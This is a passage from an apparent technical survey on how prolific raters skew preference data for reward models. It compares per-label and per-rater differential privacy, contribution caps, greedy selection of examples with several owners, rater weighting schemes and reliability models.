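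| Labels from the rater | ε for the whole rater | Highest success rate the guarantee allows | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 92% | 60% |
| 400 | 40 | 100% | 84% |

Less information leaks than the formula allows, but the observer still learns much more about a prolific rater than about an ordinary one.

Less noise leaves prolific raters more exposed. In the invented dataset, Chen and Tan's method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 48 to the number of votes for A, at the same ε and δ. An ordinary rater who reversed every label would change that number by 25, well within the noise. A prolific rater would change it by 400, more than eight standard deviations, which would be visible in the published result. The method protects each label but does little to limit the influence of the raters who gave most of the labels.

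Zhang and colleagues examine the obvious repair, which is to flip labels more often. If each rater gives m labels and the developer wants a guarantee of ε for the whole person, each label gets ε/m, and the software keeps it with probability

e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

This satisfies user-level label DP, but it makes the labels too noisy to be useful. For a rater who always prefers the same style and a total ε of 3, the last column of the table shows how often a majority of the received labels matches the rater's opinion, with ties counted as half.

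| Labels per rater (m) | True label kept | Majority matches the rater's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 57% | 68% |
| 25 | 53% | 62% |
| 50 | 51.5% | 58% |
| 400 | 50.2% | 53% |

A rater who gives 400 labels gives the developer less information than a rater who gives one. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this result, in which the estimation error grows with the square root of m. With a total ε of 3 for every rater in the invented dataset, the developer's corrected estimate of the share for A would have a standard error of about 120 percentage points. Nearly all of that error would come from the 20 prolific raters.

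### When a limit on each label is enough

If every rater gives only one label, protecting each label is the same as protecting each person. A product that asks each customer for a single judgement comes close to this, provided the developer can recognise people who use several accounts.

Limiting each label's influence also addresses some privacy concerns about raters who give many labels. A rater may not mind if others learn their general taste but may want to hide one answer to a politically charged prompt. Example-level protection covers that answer as long as the rater's other labels do not reveal it.

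The logistic loss already limits the harm from each isolated error, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread prompt. Clipping reduces that harm further, because a wrong label usually disagrees with the model and so has a large gradient. But an honest minority opinion also has a large gradient, and clipping shrinks it just as much, so clipping is safer for questions of fact than for questions of taste.

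An example-level guarantee remains useful when each rater gives only a few labels. At ε = 0.1 per label, a person with five labels has a total ε of 0.5, so capping the number of labels per rater can turn label-level protection into reasonable protection for a person.

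## Capping the number of labels per rater

A contribution cap is the simplest per-rater bound. The developer chooses a number T and uses at most T comparisons from any one rater. The developer can apply the cap during collection, by accepting no more labels from a rater who has reached it, or afterwards, by leaving out the excess from raters who supplied more than T.

The cap guarantees a minimum effective number of raters. If the dataset holds N comparisons and nobody supplied more than T of them, no rater's share exceeds T/N. The sum of the squared shares cannot exceed the largest share, so its reciprocal, the effective number of raters, is at least N/T.

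### Limits during collection

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that generates images from written prompts. At each turn a user sees two images and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the application replaces the rejected image with a new one. To keep the data reliable, the researchers limited each user to 1,000 interactions and raised the limit periodically. They also required a Gmail or Discord account and banned users who ran several copies of the application at once or judged unreasonably fast.

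The application collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, about 152 each. If the limit had stayed at 1,000, no user could have supplied more than about 0.1% of the rankings, and the effective number of raters would have been at least 969. Raising the limit lowers this minimum, which would be only 194 at a limit of 5,000. The original limit is more than six times the average contribution, so it restricts the heaviest users but leaves the inequality among everyone else unchanged.

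Kirstain and colleagues were much stricter about evaluation. They sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, split them evenly between a validation set and a test set, and kept one comparison per prompt. The training set in their experiments had 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users, and they gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt occurred. This balances the weight across prompts but not across users, so a user who wrote 100 prompts still counts about 100 times as much as a user who wrote one.

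In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set a quota instead of a cap. They asked each participant for six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. The 1,500 participants produced 8,011 conversations, short of the 9,000 the quota called for. Some participants deviated from the quota because they had technical problems, misunderstood the instructions or lost count, so the researchers also released a balanced subset that controls for these deviations.

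A quota of conversations still lets the number of comparisons vary between participants. In the opening turn a participant rates up to four responses, which gives up to six pairs, and each later turn adds one pair. Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations of two to ten turns, so six conversations could yield 42 to 90 pairs when all four models respond. The most talkative participants would contribute about twice as many pairs as the least talkative, compared with 16 times as many in the invented dataset.

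They also applied quotas to countries. Outside Britain and the United States, most workers on their recruitment platform lived in Europe or North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies and sized them to represent each world region similarly. A cap per rater could not have achieved this, because it does not affect who takes part.

The main advantage of a limit during collection is that the developer can collect the remaining labels from other people. In the invented dataset, a limit of 25 would have saved 7,500 labels, enough for 300 more raters at 25 labels each. The effective number of raters would then have been 400 for the same 10,000 comparisons, whereas discarding labels afterwards gives at most 100. However, the developer must choose the limit before knowing how much raters differ. Raising the limit gradually, as Kirstain and colleagues did, postpones part of that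 choice.

### Discarding labels after collection

Most datasets come without such limits, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, treats contribution bounding as part of data preparation. The developer then has to decide which of a prolific rater's labels to keep. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) keeps the first T examples from each person. One algorithm in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) draws T of a person's items at random.

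The first 25 of a rater's 400 comparisons all come from the start of that rater's work, when the developer may have been testing an older model or a narrower set of prompts. A random sample covers the whole period. Hata and colleagues found that crowdworkers' accuracy hardly changes over time, which suggests that early labels are about as careful as late ones. The case for random selection therefore rests on the possible differences in models and prompts.

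Keeping only the labels that look best or most informative can break a privacy guarantee. Suppose the developer picks labels using a model trained on everyone's data. Removing one rater would change that model, and with it the choice of other raters' labels, so the capped datasets with and without that rater would differ by more than that rater's labels. Keeping each rater's first T labels, or T at random, avoids this because the choice for one rater does not depend on anyone else's data.

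The developer should also make the selection only once. If the software drew a new random 25 of a prolific rater's 400 labels for each pass through the data, it would use about 258 different labels from that rater over 16 passes.

In the invented dataset, where the 20 prolific raters always prefer style A and the 80 ordinary raters always prefer B, a cap has these effects:

| Cap | Comparisons left | Effective number of raters | Support for A | Fitted lead of A |
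|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 31 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 64 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 90 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 100 | 20% | −1.39 |

The majority changes at a cap of 100, where the 20 prolific raters supply 2,000 labels, as many as the 80 ordinary raters. At a cap of 25, every rater counts equally and the support for A matches the share of raters who prefer it. Lowering the cap further only wastes data, since a cap of 10 would leave the developer with 1,000 comparisons and the support for A would still be 20%.

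A cap loses the most information when raters are interchangeable. A cap of 25 then discards three quarters of the evidence and doubles the standard error of the fitted lead. Most real raters probably fall between this case and the invented one, with some noise and some stable taste. Suppose the correlation between any two labels from the same rater is 0.05. For estimating the population's opinion, m labels from one person then carry as much information as m / (1 + 0.05(m − 1)) labels from different people. This is 11 for 25 labels and 19 for 400, so the last 375 labels add only about as much as eight labels from eight new people. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proposes reducing the weight of such data instead of discarding it.

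Any cap requires the developer to know who gave each label. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the resulting conflict with data minimisation, the principle of storing as little personal information as possible. A developer who could otherwise delete the identifiers has to keep them to count each person's contributions, and must also decide which identifiers belong to the same person.

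*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that computes statistics about how people use AI tools. The system limits how much each unit can contribute and then adds noise, but a unit is currently one upload from one device. A person's uploads are therefore counted separately, which makes the limit closer to a per-example bound than to a per-rater bound.

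### The best cap for a noisy count

Differential privacy gives a second reason for a cap. To hide whether a person took part, the noise must be about as large as the most that person could have contributed, so one rater with 400 labels can force the developer to add far more noise than the other raters need. Amin and colleagues work out the best cap for the simplest case, a private estimate of a total. Let xᵢ be the number of labels from rater i. The developer caps each rater's number at T, adds up the results and adds random noise:

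estimate = Σ min(xᵢ, T) + noise

Removing one rater changes the capped sum by at most T. Noise from the Laplace distribution with scale T/ε therefore gives user-level differential privacy with δ = 0, and the average size of this noise is exactly T/ε. The other source of error is the labels above the cap, which the sum leaves out. Together,

expected error ≤ T/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T)

Raising the cap T by one label increases the noise by 1/ε but recovers one label from every rater still above the cap. If more than 1/ε raters are above it, raising the cap reduces the error bound, and if fewer are, lowering it does. The best cap is therefore the number of labels given by the rater with the ⌈1/ε⌉th most labels, where the brackets mean rounding up. Amin and colleagues show that the true error is never less than half the bound, so minimising the bound instead loses little precision. They call the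 result in some ways counter-intuitive, because the best cap depends only on how many raters exceed it, not on how far they exceed it.

At ε = 0.1 the developer looks for the tenth-largest contribution, which in the invented dataset is 400, so no cap is needed. At ε = 0.02 it is the fiftieth-largest, which is 25. The bound on the error in the total of 10,000 labels comes out as follows:

| Cap | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 |
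|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| 25 | 7,750 | 8,000 | 8,750 |

At ε = 0.05, exactly 20 raters (1/ε) exceed any cap between 25 and 400, so all these caps are equally good. The errors are very large because 100 people are too few to hide one of them at such small values of ε. At ε = 1 the best cap is still 400, and the noise averages 400 labels, or 4% of the total.

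Amin and colleagues count every discarded label as an error because their target is the pooled total. At ε = 0.1 their rule keeps all 400 labels from each prolific rater, which leaves the support for A at 80%. For a developer who wants every rater to count equally, a lower cap both improves representation and reduces noise. The trade-off between bias and noise therefore exists only for a developer who treats the pooled data as the truth. Suppose the developer treats the number of labels per rater as public and protects only their content. One rater can then change the number of votes for A by at most the cap T, and the average noise in A's share is T/(ε × labels kept). At ε = 1 this is 4 percentage points without a cap, 2.5 at a cap of 100, 1.7 at 50 and 1 at 25. A cap below 25 does not reduce noise further, because the number of labels kept falls in proportion to the cap.

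Amin and colleagues then extend the analysis from counting to training. For one standard method, which adds noise to the finished weights of a smooth model, the error from the noise grows with the square of the cap for a fixed number of examples. They also show that more data does not remove the problem, because in their model each new example comes from a randomly drawn user, and active users are more likely to be drawn. A person who supplies 4% of 10,000 examples will also supply about 4% of a million, so the developer must still either discard much of that person's data or add noise in proportion to it.

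### Fixed percentiles and private estimates

A common rule of thumb sets the cap at the median contribution. By the argument above, the median is the best cap only when half the number of raters equals 1/ε. With 100 raters, that means ε = 0.02, and the median is the best cap in the invented dataset at that value. At ε = 0.1, the rule still sets the cap at 25, which raises the error bound from 4,000 with the best cap to 7,750.

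Amin and colleagues tested the rule on MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people, by estimating the total number of ratings privately. A cap at the median leaves about 69,000 people above it, which is the right number for an ε of about 0.000015. A cap at the 95th percentile leaves about 6,900, which is right for an ε ten times larger. At ε = 0.01, only 100 people should exceed the cap, so it should be near the 99.9th percentile. Over 1,000 runs per setting, each fixed percentile came close to the best result only around one value of ε. It cut off too many ratings at larger values and required too much noise at smaller ones.

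The best cap depends on the data, so using it can reveal something about the raters. Developers therefore estimate the relevant percentile with a differentially private method, which uses up part of the privacy allowance. *Click Without Compromise* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2024) does this for online advertising, with a separate cap for each day. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) suggests starting from the 99th percentile of a sample, estimated privately if necessary, and then testing values around it.

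In the same paper, the best cap depended heavily on the measure of error. The researchers tried caps from 1 to 50 on synthetic data at ε = 6. A cap of about 25 minimised the sum of the absolute errors, and a cap of about 30 minimised the Euclidean distance. A cap of about 5 kept the most categories in the published result, because the system can publish a category only if it exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with the cap.

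Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, criticise Amin and colleagues for ignoring the error in the private estimate of the cap. They simulated datasets of 127 and 101 people and used half the privacy allowance to estimate the cap. The capped estimate of the mean was slightly worse than one with no cap, because too little of the allowance was left for estimating the mean.

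The loss of accuracy is much smaller with many people. Liu, Suresh and colleagues estimated word counts from Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, and also ran simulations with 500,000 people. They used ε = 0.1 to choose the cap and ε = 1 for the counts. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total count.

| Data | Best cap in hindsight | Privately chosen cap | Median | 90th percentile |
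|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 100 words | 0.8% | 2.9% | 60% | 27% |
| Tweets, 1,000 words | 12.5% | 14.8% | 59% | 27% |
| Simulated, people differ, 200 categories | 4.6% | 4.6% | 70% | 17% |
| Simulated, people alike, 200 categories | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers took the median and 90th percentile caps directly from the data, without using any of the privacy budget, and these caps still did worse. Private estimation therefore seems sensible for a product with many thousands of users. For a pool of 100 raters, a limit announced before collection is probably better, since it reveals nothing about them and so uses none of the privacy budget.

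Liu, Suresh and colleagues also extended the rule from one total to a histogram, a set of counts for d categories. Every count needs its own noise, so the total noise is d times as large. The rule therefore lowers the cap as d grows, setting it at the ⌈d/ε⌉th-largest contribution, and the resulting error is at most twice that of the best possible cap. In the invented dataset at ε = 0.1, the cap should be 400 for a single total but 25, the 100th-largest contribution, for separate counts in ten categories.

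Rameshwar and Tandon found that, for estimating averages, discarding labels is not the best strategy in the worst case. Their method treats the number of labels per person as public. It keeps every label but pulls a prolific person's labels towards the middle of the scale until that person's total can vary by at most a threshold T. When estimating one average, T is the ⌈2/ε⌉th-largest label count. At ε = 0.05, T is 25 in the invented dataset. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, each of a prolific rater's 400 labels becomes 0.53 or 0.47, and the ordinary raters' labels stay at 0. The average noise in the estimated support for A falls from 80 percentage points to 5, but the estimate before noise is 42.5%, which matches neither the pooled share of 80% nor the 20% of raters who prefer A.

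In their simulations, this method clearly beat both the capped estimate and the one with no cap. The simulated values were independent draws, and the researchers replaced each person's values with their average before clipping. Such averages cluster near the middle of the scale, so pulling them closer to it does little harm. Raters with strong, consistent opinions have averages near the ends of the scale, where the method distorts most.

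### Examples that belong to several people

So far each label has had one owner, so the developer could apply the cap to each rater separately. Some examples have several owners, such as a group conversation or a comparison whose label is the majority vote of four raters. Keeping such an example counts toward every owner's cap, so choosing which of one person's examples to keep limits the choices for others.

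When several raters own each example, a cap can sharply reduce the data. If each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons were one indivisible example owned by its four raters, a cap of 25 per rater would leave at most 1,418 comparisons (227 raters × 25 / 4). If the developer can store the four labels as separate records, the same cap allows up to 5,675 labels, and each could be on a different comparison.

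Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, study this problem using email as the motivating example. If Alice writes to Bob about his recovery from surgery, the message contains Bob's secret, but a system that assigns each email only to its sender would count it as Alice's. The researchers assign each email to its sender and all its recipients. Their guarantee, fixed-graph differential privacy, applies when the list of who owns which example stays fixed and the content of all of one person's examples can change. It is weaker than a guarantee that covers removing the person entirely. Removal would free places under other people's caps, so the developer might select quite different examples from the rest of the data.

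Finding the largest selection that respects every cap is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. This is true even with a cap of one. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm with cap k:

1. Sort the examples by number of owners, fewest first.
2. Take the next example and check how many selected examples each of its owners already has.
3. Keep the example if every owner has fewer than k. Otherwise skip it.
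4. Continue to the end of the list.

For example, suppose four people, A, B, C and D, exchange five emails, and each person is capped at two. The owners of the emails are AB, BD, BC, CD and ABC. The algorithm keeps AB and BD, then skips BC because B has reached the cap. It keeps CD and skips ABC for the same reason. No selection could include more than these three emails, since B takes part in every email except CD.

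Ganesh and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1.9 million scientific abstracts, treating each paper's authors as the owners of its abstract. They compared the algorithm's selection with the largest possible selection, which an exact solver could find only for caps of two and three.

| Cap | Greedy selection | Largest selection | Greedy, repeats allowed | Different papers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
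| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 | 442,902 | 370,019 |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 | 651,409 | 475,831 |

The greedy algorithm found about 98.7% of the largest selection. When the researchers trained a small language model with DP-SGD on each selection, the greedy one needed at most 1.25% more noise and raised the test loss by at most 0.25%. The cap itself lost far more data, since a cap of three discarded more than 70% of the 1.7 million papers in the training set.

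The last two columns show a variant that goes through the list repeatedly and may select a paper again while its authors are still under the cap. The repeats enlarge the dataset, which reduces the noise needed. On the abstracts, this lowered the test loss at every ε and every cap the researchers tried. On a synthetic logistic regression, repeats helped only when ε was below about 1, or about 2 when a few people owned most of the examples. At higher values the noise was already small, and the distortion from repeating some examples outweighed the benefit.

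The greedy algorithm favours examples with few owners because it takes them first and because each uses up fewer places. To measure the effect of this bias, Ganesh and colleagues trained on a random selection of the same size with the same noise, ignoring the caps. The random selection gave a noticeably lower test loss, and the difference was about as large as the effect of dividing ε by 1.4 or more. Papers with more than the median number of authors were at least as useful for training as a random mixture, so the algorithm was discarding some of the best data.

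They tried to correct the bias by alternating between examples with few owners and examples with many, in 80 proportions. This improved accuracy on the synthetic task, but on the abstracts the best choice at every ε was to keep as many examples as possible and accept the bias. These tests used a very small model, and the researchers calculated the noise for larger batches than those they trained on, to imitate a developer with more computing power. The best choice could be different for a large reward model.

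The greedy algorithm also has to process examples one after another, which is slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that runs in parallel rounds. In each round, the software proposes as many examples for each person below the cap as that person has places left. It selects an example only if it was proposed for all its owners in that round, and it drops the remaining examples of anyone who has reached the cap. By default, everyone shares one random order of examples, because with separate orders an example would rarely be proposed for all its owners at once. The short paper has no experiments. This version does not sort by number of owners, but an example with many owners still needs more proposals at once, so some of the bias probably remains.

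In preference data, the bias would affect comparisons that several people judged. Developers often have several raters label the same comparison to measure how much they disagree, so a cap on jointly owned examples would first remove the data that helps developers tell careless labels from differences in taste.

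## Weighting raters instead of discarding their labels

A cap of 25 labels per rater discards three quarters of the invented dataset. The developer can instead keep every label and multiply each comparison's loss by a weight w, which makes the comparison's gradient w(p − y)x. If every label from a rater with m labels has the weight 1/m, the rater's total gradient is the average of m gradients, so its length is at most that of the longest one. In a linear model with features no longer than L, this lowers the bound on a prolific rater's total gradient from 800L to 2L. In the invented dataset, these weights change the fitted lead of A from 1.39 to −1.39, exactly as a cap of 25 does.

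### The average over labels and the average over raters

The right weights depend on what the reward model should estimate, so the developer has to decide that first. Medical researchers face the same decision in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a fictional trial in which the treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 participants and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant counts equally and 3 if every cluster does.

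Both numbers are correct. Kahan and colleagues recommend the average over participants when a hospital programme aims to reduce deaths, because it gives the effect on the patient population. When a trial aims to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest. They call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand, and advise researchers to specify it at the start.

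If we compare preference data to a cluster-randomized trial, raters correspond to clusters, such as hospitals, and labels correspond to participants. Pooling the data estimates an average over labels, but reward learning usually targets an average over raters. The case for counting raters equally is stronger than the case for counting hospitals equally, because 400 labels from one rater are still one person's opinion. The average over labels makes sense when a product's developer wants to satisfy as many requests as possible, whoever makes them. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus document on cluster-randomized trials, also allows equal weight for each period within a cluster. For raters, this would stop one busy month from dominating a person's contribution.

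Trial statisticians use the term informative cluster size for the link between label counts and preferences that makes the two averages differ.

### What repeated labels from one rater are worth

The value of a rater's second label depends on how much it resembles the first. Code each label as 1 for A and 0 for B, and treat it as the sum of the population average, the rater's personal deviation from it (with variance τ²) and random noise (with variance σ²). Any two labels from the same rater share the personal deviation, so their correlation is

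ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Averaging m labels from one rater reduces the noise but not the personal deviation. If s² = τ² + σ² is the variance of a single label, the variance of the average is

τ² + σ²/m = s² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

The average of n labels from n different raters has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent labels the m labels are worth:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0, a rater's m labels count as m independent labels. If ρ = 1, as in the invented dataset, where each rater always gives the same answer, they count as one. For values in between, the equivalent number of independent labels grows with m but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.05 the limit is 20, so a prolific rater's 400 labels count as only about 19 independent labels, while an ordinary rater's 25 count as about 11.

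The most precise average weights each rater by this worth. These weights are called minimum-variance or inverse-variance weights. At ρ = 0.05, the 20 prolific raters have a total weight of 382 and the 80 ordinary raters have a total weight of 909, so the prolific raters get about 30% of the weight. The last column of the table gives each method's precision as the number of independent labels that would be equally informative about the population, assuming that raters' preferences are unrelated to how many labels they give.

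| Method | Weight of the 20 prolific raters | Worth in independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | 80% | 581 |
| Minimum-variance weights | 30% | 1,291 |
| Equal weight per rater | 20% | 1,237 |
| Cap of 25 labels per rater | 20% | 1,136 |

Pooling is the least precise method, although it uses all 10,000 labels and counts them equally. Weighting raters equally is almost as precise as the best possible weighting, and slightly more precise than a cap because it uses the extra labels to measure each prolific rater's opinion more accurately.

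The minimum-variance weights depend heavily on ρ. The prolific raters would get half the weight at ρ = 0.01 but 22% at ρ = 0.2. A rater may also have a low ρ on questions of fact and a high ρ on questions of style, in which case no single weight suits all of that rater's labels.

Weighting raters equally becomes inefficient when many of them give very few labels, as customers of a product often do. Suppose 100 more people each gave one label. With equal weights, half the total weight would go to those 100 noisy labels, and the dataset's worth would fall from 1,237 independent labels to 370. With minimum-variance weights, the dataset's worth would rise to 1,391.

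### Bias from minimum-variance weights

Minimum-variance weights assume that the opinions of prolific and ordinary raters come from the same population. Suppose prolific raters choose A in 70% of their comparisons on average and ordinary raters in 50%. The average over labels is then 66% and the average over raters is 54%. Minimum-variance weights give 56% at ρ = 0.05 and 60% at ρ = 0.01. The estimate therefore depends on how much raters' labels vary, which is irrelevant to whether the average should be over labels or over raters.

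Kahan and colleagues show the same problem in standard trial methods, whose weights depend on cluster size and on the correlation within clusters. The bias remains however large the sample is, and it affects estimates of both averages. In their fictional trial, the two averages are 1.4 and 3, but the formula above with ρ = 0.05 gives a treatment effect of about 2.2. Kahan and colleagues recommend giving equal weight either to each participant or to each cluster, depending on the estimand.

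*Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) notes that the standard methods are unbiased and notably more precise when cluster size is not informative, and it develops tests for informative cluster size. A developer could similarly test whether prolific raters choose differently from others. In the invented dataset at ρ = 0.05, however, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

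Such a test seems unnecessary here, because equal weights would remove the bias and raise the standard error of the estimated support for A only from 1.39 to 1.42 percentage points. Minimum-variance weights are more attractive when many raters give only one or two labels, because equal weights then lose much more precision.

### What equal weights leave unsolved

Equal weights make each rater count once, but they can't recover the average of raters' scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this with only two annotators and two responses, where each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Even a perfectly representative dataset shows only how often people choose each response, and many different pairs of annotators produce the same frequency. If response 1 wins 60% of the time, both annotators may choose it 60% of the time, which gives it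 an average lead in score of 0.41. Or one may choose it 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, which gives it an average lead of 2.76. The average lead grows without limit as the first annotator's rate approaches 100% and the second's approaches 20%.

The proof assumes that the algorithm doesn't know who gave each label. With identifiers and many labels per rater, a developer could fit a separate model to each person, but the scores of people who almost never change their answer would still be hard to estimate. Weighting raters equally therefore estimates the share of raters who prefer a response, so a very certain rater has no more influence than a fairly certain one.

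Equal weights also cannot make the raters representative of anyone else. If 80 of 100 raters prefer B because the recruitment platform attracts people with that taste, the weighted average still reports 80%. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that models trained to recognise offensive language did worse when their annotators were not representative. Its remedy comes from survey research:

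1. Find out which personal characteristics affect whether people take part and how they label.
2. Collect these characteristics from annotators, and the corresponding figures for the population from a census or a good survey.
3. Calculate weights that make the annotators match the population.
4. Use the weights in training. PAIR does this by duplicating labels.

This improved the models' calibration without any new labels, though its effect was harder to assess for hate speech, which is rarer. The weights also reduce precision. Suppose 30 of the 100 raters are over 50, but half the population is. Giving each age group half the total weight lowers the effective number of raters from 100 to 84.

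Population weights work only if the chosen characteristics predict preferences. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured how participants in PRISM used its 0 to 100 rating scale and compared the results with their age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in raters' baseline scores. This finding is about scale use, not preferences, but it suggests that demographic groups are a poor substitute for data on individual raters.

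### Evidence from crowdsourced labels

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested whether giving prolific workers less weight improves accuracy. They divided each vote by the worker's propensity, the estimated probability that this worker answers this task. If a worker is equally likely to answer any task, the propensity is proportional to the worker's number of labels, so every worker gets about the same total weight.

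For four datasets with known correct answers, the table gives the correlation between workers' propensity and their accuracy, and the share of correct results with two labels per task.

| Task | Correlation | Majority vote | Propensity-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | −0.384 | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| Order of events | −0.377 | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 0.062 | 97.3% | 97.9% |
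| Sentiment | 0.097 | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The weights helped most where prolific workers were less accurate. In the first two datasets, some workers answered many tasks but were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. With eight labels per task, the gain on textual entailment shrank to about one percentage point, and on event ordering the weighted vote did slightly worse than the plain majority vote. In simulations, the majority vote did better whenever prolific workers were at least as accurate as the others, because the weights then discounted workers who were as good as the rest or better.

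Ueda and colleagues point out that a developer usually cannot know the correlation in advance, because measuring accuracy requires the correct answers. Preference data has no correct answers, but a developer who wants the average over raters does not need them. The relevant relation is between how many labels raters give and what they prefer, and the developer can observe both.

They also added artificial workers who answered every task. When these workers colluded by giving the same random answer, all the unweighted methods became much less accurate, including those that estimate each worker's ability. Propensity weights consistently improved the results, because workers who answer everything have a high propensity and so get a low weight.

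### More weight for reliable raters

There is also an argument for giving some prolific raters more weight. If the questions have right answers, the labels of a rater who is usually right deserve to count more, and raters with many labels are the easiest to assess. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, which assumes that each task has one true answer and each rater has fixed error rates. An algorithm estimates the answers from the votes, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, then estimates the error rates by comparing each rater's votes with those answers. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

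In the simplest case, with two possible answers and independent errors, a worker who is right with probability q gets the weight ln(q/(1 − q)). That is 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%, so one worker at 90% outweighs five at 60%. In the textual entailment data of Ueda and colleagues, the model reached 92.5% accuracy with eight labels per task, compared with 89.6% for the majority vote. With two labels per task it did worse than the majority vote, probably because workers overlapped too little for the model to estimate their error rates.

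Recent work applies similar methods to preferences. *Users as Annotators*, the study of choices between a stronger and a weaker model, expresses each user's attentiveness as a number η between 0 and 1:

P(user prefers the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, for example 0.74. A careless user chooses the stronger model 50% of the time. The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, estimated every user's η, and trained a language model on labels from the most attentive 80%. The trained model beat its untrained version in 64% to 73% of comparisons, compared with 58% to 67% without the filter.

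The researchers also tested two response models of equal quality (μ = 0.5). Filtering made no difference in this case, since attentive and careless users choose the stronger model equally often. Removing users by their true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref and gives less weight to the less reliable ones during training. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, the win rate rose from 39.3% to 44.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 26.4% to 28.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Most annotators had high estimated reliability, but a substantial minority were given less weight.

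All these methods measure reliability by agreement, so they cannot distinguish a careless rater from one with an honest minority view. In the Dawid-Skene model, a rater who consistently prefers what others reject has an estimated accuracy below 50% and therefore a negative weight, so each of that rater's votes counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Suppose several raters judged every comparison in the invented dataset, and either the prolific or the ordinary raters cast most of the votes on each one. The model would estimate that the other group is always wrong, even if that group was the ordinary raters, who are 80% of the people.

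*Users as Annotators* describes the same ambiguity in its formula. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and an inattentive user (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. The researchers resolve this by assuming that all users share one known μ, and suggest grouping users by their prompts when that assumption is false. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's answers would still look careless. The experiments could not detect this harm, because a single reward model made the choices of every attentive user. The gains of *RE-PO* have a similar limitation. They were measured by one judge with one set of tastes, so they can't show whether the annotators who lost weight were careless or just had different tastes.

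Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse the common practice of checking raters against an expert. The more careful a rater is, the more the agreement rate depends on whether the rater shares the expert's taste. If an expert prefers a response 80% of the time and a careful rater prefers it 20% of the time, they agree on 32% of labels, which is less than the 50% expected from random labelling. Even with similar tastes, the researchers calculated that on three of four preference datasets an auditor would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to identify careless raters with reasonable confidence, because most comparisons were close.

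They propose showing raters some comparisons twice and measuring how often the two labels match:

P(labels match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

In this formula η is the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully, and δ measures how inconsistent the rater is even when careful. The rate does not depend on anyone else's opinion, so a rater with unusual but stable tastes passes. But the test measures only the product η(1 − δ), so a careful rater who finds most comparisons close can look careless. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it also passes.

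*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests using consistency to set each label's weight in the training loss, as a gentler alternative to excluding raters, which may discard valid information along with noise. A developer who does this should also decide whether the weights apply to labels or to people. If a careful rater's 400 labels all keep full weight, that rater still has 16 times the influence of an equally careful rater with 25 labels.

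### Modelling each rater's scale

Some disagreement comes from how people use a rating scale, which a model can correct without judging anyone unreliable. Raj used the 0 to 100 scores that PRISM participants gave to responses. For each participant, he fitted a straight line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so he pulled each one towards the average line, keeping this share of the individual estimate:

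ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

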